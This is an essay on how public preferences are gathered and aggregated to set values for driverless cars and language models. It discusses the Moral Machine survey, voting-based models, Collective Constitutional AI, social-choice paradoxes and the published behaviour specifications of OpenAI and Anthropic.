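The best-known survey on driverless cars is the Moral Machine, a website built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports almost 40 million decisions from visitors in 233 countries and territories. In each scenario, a driverless car could not stop, and the visitor chose which of two groups it should kill. Visitors most strongly preferred to spare people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old.

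Some scenarios contrasted people crossing legally with people crossing against the signal. Visitors generally preferred to spare those who obeyed the law, but visitors from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of jaywalkers. A carmaker that followed the survey would have to choose between one worldwide penalty for jaywalking and a different one for each country, and both options are unattractive because the penalty is death.

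No one was required to follow the results of the Moral Machine survey. In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the German government had already rejected choosing victims by age or sex. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) reports that Edmond Awad said the project's original purpose was purely descriptive, but that he and some of his co-authors also proposed using the data to automate decisions.

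*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects that leaving the victims' race out of such a system is itself an ethical choice. The resulting values are then neither an accurate record of the culture nor grounded in ethics. Visitors to the site also chose to take part and were disproportionately young men. They could not say that the car should have approached the crossing more slowly, although its speed affects how often such emergencies happen.

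Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, also asked people which cars they would buy. They ran six online surveys with 1,928 American participants. In one, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its single passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants approved of other people buying cars like that, but preferred their own car to protect its passengers. On a scale from 0 to 100, their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without a law requiring the sacrifice and 21 with it.

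These answers were about imaginary crashes in cars that nobody could yet buy, so they are weak evidence about sales. But they suggest that people judge a rule differently when it applies to their own car, much as drivers condemn speeding and then admit to it. A survey about the 30 km/h street could have the same problem. Residents might answer 30 km/h when asked how fast cars should pass their house, but 38 when asked how fast a car should take them home.

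### Models that vote on people's behalf

A survey covers only the cases it lists, but a self-driving car will meet others. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built models to predict how people would vote in new cases. They used the answers of 1.3 million Moral Machine visitors to estimate how much weight each person gave to features such as the number and age of the victims. They then averaged the weights into a single model of the whole electorate, which can quickly choose an option in a dilemma that no visitor saw. The system was a demonstration, and its voters were self-selected.

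Averaging can also give a minority less than its share of influence. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) analyses a population of two groups, where the members of each group agree with one another. Even if everybody answers honestly, the smaller group wins a smaller proportion of the disputes than its share of the population, and the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more.

Suppose people weigh only a car's delay and the room it leaves cyclists, and that cyclists are 30% of the voters. Suppose also that each group's weights form an arrow of the same length, with the disputed cases spread evenly between the two arrows. Cyclists win about 26% of the disputes if the arrows are at right angles, and about 13% if they are 150 degrees apart. If both groups misstate their weights to gain influence, the voting may never settle, but if it does, the majority wins every dispute.

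412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that collects surplus food and decides which organisation receives each donation, came closer to using such votes in practice. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with a small number of the charity's donors, volunteers, recipients and staff. Each participant built a model of their own priorities, for example by comparing pairs of possible recipients, and checked that it represented their views. The models then ranked the recipients for each donation, and a voting rule combined the rankings.

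The participants also decided how much each group's vote should count, and gave the largest share to the staff. In tests on past donations, the system selected places in greater need than those the staff had chosen, without making journeys longer. It only made recommendations, and the staff still made the final decisions. The project had far fewer participants than the Moral Machine, but they knew the charity's work and would be affected by the results.

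### Rules from a thousand Americans

In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues asked the public for general rules instead of verdicts on cases. A constitution here is a list of principles that a language model uses during training to criticise and revise its own answers. The AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, recruited about 1,000 American adults, chosen to be representative by age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

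As *C3AI* (2025) explains, the researchers used the votes to select statements, then grouped and rewrote them by hand as principles and trained a model on them. About half of the ideas in this public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The model trained on it showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's version and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics and helpfulness. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) sees this as a sign that more democratic alignment is possible, but notes that the process is a kind of majority rule.

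Participants disagreed on some questions, such as whether a chatbot should put the common good above individual liberty. The constitution excludes statements that divided them, so it mostly covers matters on which they already agreed. The same method applied to driving would probably produce a rule against hitting pedestrians but not one about how fast to drive past them.

The result had some influence but was not binding, and Anthropic decided what to adopt. It trained a research model on the public constitution and later used one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, in training its Claude 3 models. *Value pluralism and AI value alignment* argues that collective projects can fall short of democratic legitimacy, because the range of values they could have reached is much larger than developers usually recognise.

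According to *Paper in AI & Society* (2025), a notice from their research group, MINT, Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that three leading methods, including constitutional AI, do not provide enough justification or legitimacy where people reasonably disagree. Steingrüber and Baum reply that these methods are techniques for putting values into a system and are compatible with any way of choosing those values. That seems right, but it means that using a constitution does not make a system more democratic, since either the public or a few employees could have written it.

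Participants in the Anthropic project could not reply to each other, so the project was closer to a running vote than a discussion. Britain's *CAV public acceptability dialogue* (2019) brought together about 150 members of the public for workshops on automated vehicles, where they could question specialists and hear each other's reasons. They wanted proof that the vehicles were safe, clarity about who would be accountable, and independent oversight. The government had commissioned the dialogue as advice and did not have to follow it. The public's requests were also too general to settle whether a car may cross a solid line. To decide that, a panel would need specific cases and figures on risk and delay.

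### Thirteen people and one street

Social choice theory studies how to combine individual views into a collective decision. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI developers should use the theory whenever the people giving feedback disagree. It shows how much the result depends on who votes, on what question and by which rule, but it can't establish which values are right.

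Suppose seven drivers who use the 30 km/h street say how fast an automated car should go there. Five want 45 km/h and two want 33, so the median is 45. Then six pedestrians join the vote, all wanting 30, and the median of the thirteen answers falls to 33. Nobody changed their mind, so the choice of who votes decided the outcome. Inviting four more drivers who want 45 would bring the median back to 45.

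| Who votes | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Seven drivers | Median | 45 km/h |
| Seven drivers and six pedestrians | Median | 33 km/h |
| The same thirteen | Mean | 36 km/h |
| The same thirteen | Most first choices | 30 km/h |
| The same thirteen, but three of the pedestrians want 28 | Most first choices | 45 km/h |
| The same thirteen, with each pedestrian counted twice | Median | 30 km/h |

In the fifth row, three pedestrians switch their votes from 30 km/h to a slower speed. The five drivers who want 45 km/h are then the largest group, so the car goes much faster.

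The mean has a different weakness, because it rewards exaggeration. If those five drivers asked for 80 km/h instead of 45, the mean would rise from 36 to 50, while the median would stay at 33.

The last row can be defended. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* draws on the philosopher John Broome to argue that fairness means respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength. A pedestrian's claim not to be killed is stronger than a driver's claim to arrive a minute earlier. But somebody has to decide how much stronger, and the factor of two in the table is arbitrary.

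The list of options can also change the result. In a Borda count, each voter ranks the options, and an option earns a point for every option the voter ranks below it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite research showing that the usual way of training language models on many people's comparisons is equivalent to this rule.

If each of the seven drivers prefers speeds closer to their favourite, a ballot of 30, 33 and 45 km/h gives 45 the win over 33 by 10 points to 9. If the organisers add 31, which is nobody's first choice, 33 wins by 16 points to 15. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys work on when alignment methods provably violate properties that people would want from a way of combining views.

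Speeds are fairly easy to vote on because they fall on a single scale, but the options for a driver behind a double-parked van do not. Suppose a third of voters prefer waiting to squeezing past, and squeezing past to crossing the line. Another third rank squeezing past first, then crossing, then waiting. The last third rank crossing first, then waiting, then squeezing past. Two-thirds then prefer waiting to squeezing past, two-thirds prefer squeezing past to crossing, and two-thirds prefer crossing to waiting, so every option loses to another. Gabriel cites theorems by Kenneth Arrow and others showing that any rule for turning individual rankings into a consistent overall ranking must violate some very mild condition of reasonableness. Officials therefore have to choose which condition to violate, preferably before they know which option that choice favours.

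### Behaviour documents for language models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are the two best-known documents describing how language models should behave. Each company wrote its own document and decided what to do with outside comments.

OpenAI revised the *Model Spec* several times in 2025. That August, it reported in *Collective alignment* that it had asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to sensitive prompts. Their views mostly agreed with the *Model Spec*. Where they differed, OpenAI adopted some changes and postponed or rejected others.

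Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026, written mainly by the philosopher Amanda Askell. The company took comments from outside experts and from earlier versions of Claude. In its account of the drafting, it doesn't mention a public vote like the one in its earlier project.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out that a written constitution at least lets outsiders see what the company chose, unlike training on crowdworkers' choices, which are opaque.

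Both companies had to decide what to do about norms that people state and then break. Most people say that lying is wrong, yet many tell white lies, such as claiming to love a present they dislike. A model that only imitated people would do the same. Anthropic's constitution forbids white lies, which is a stricter standard than most people follow and probably stricter than many approve of. One of its reasons, similar to the argument about fleets, is that Claude talks to so many people that lies which seem harmless individually could damage trust in it generally. OpenAI's *Model Spec* also tells the model not to mislead users by default, but lets users override this, for instance by asking it to play a character.

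A written principle still leaves decisions to whoever applies it. If someone proudly shows a chatbot a bad poem, a rule of honesty does not settle how blunt the chatbot should be. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites findings that the principles conflict or favour neither answer in a substantial share of the comparisons used for training. The people labelling those comparisons have to decide for themselves. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) likens these labellers to judges and argues that current methods give them too much discretion, with too little scrutiny.

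A public vote on the principles would not cover these decisions. Razeghi argues that many of them appear only in the answers a model gives in use, so auditors who test it on a fixed set of other texts can miss failures. Similarly, if a town voted for automated cars to leave cyclists "reasonable room", somebody would still have to measure the gaps the cars left.
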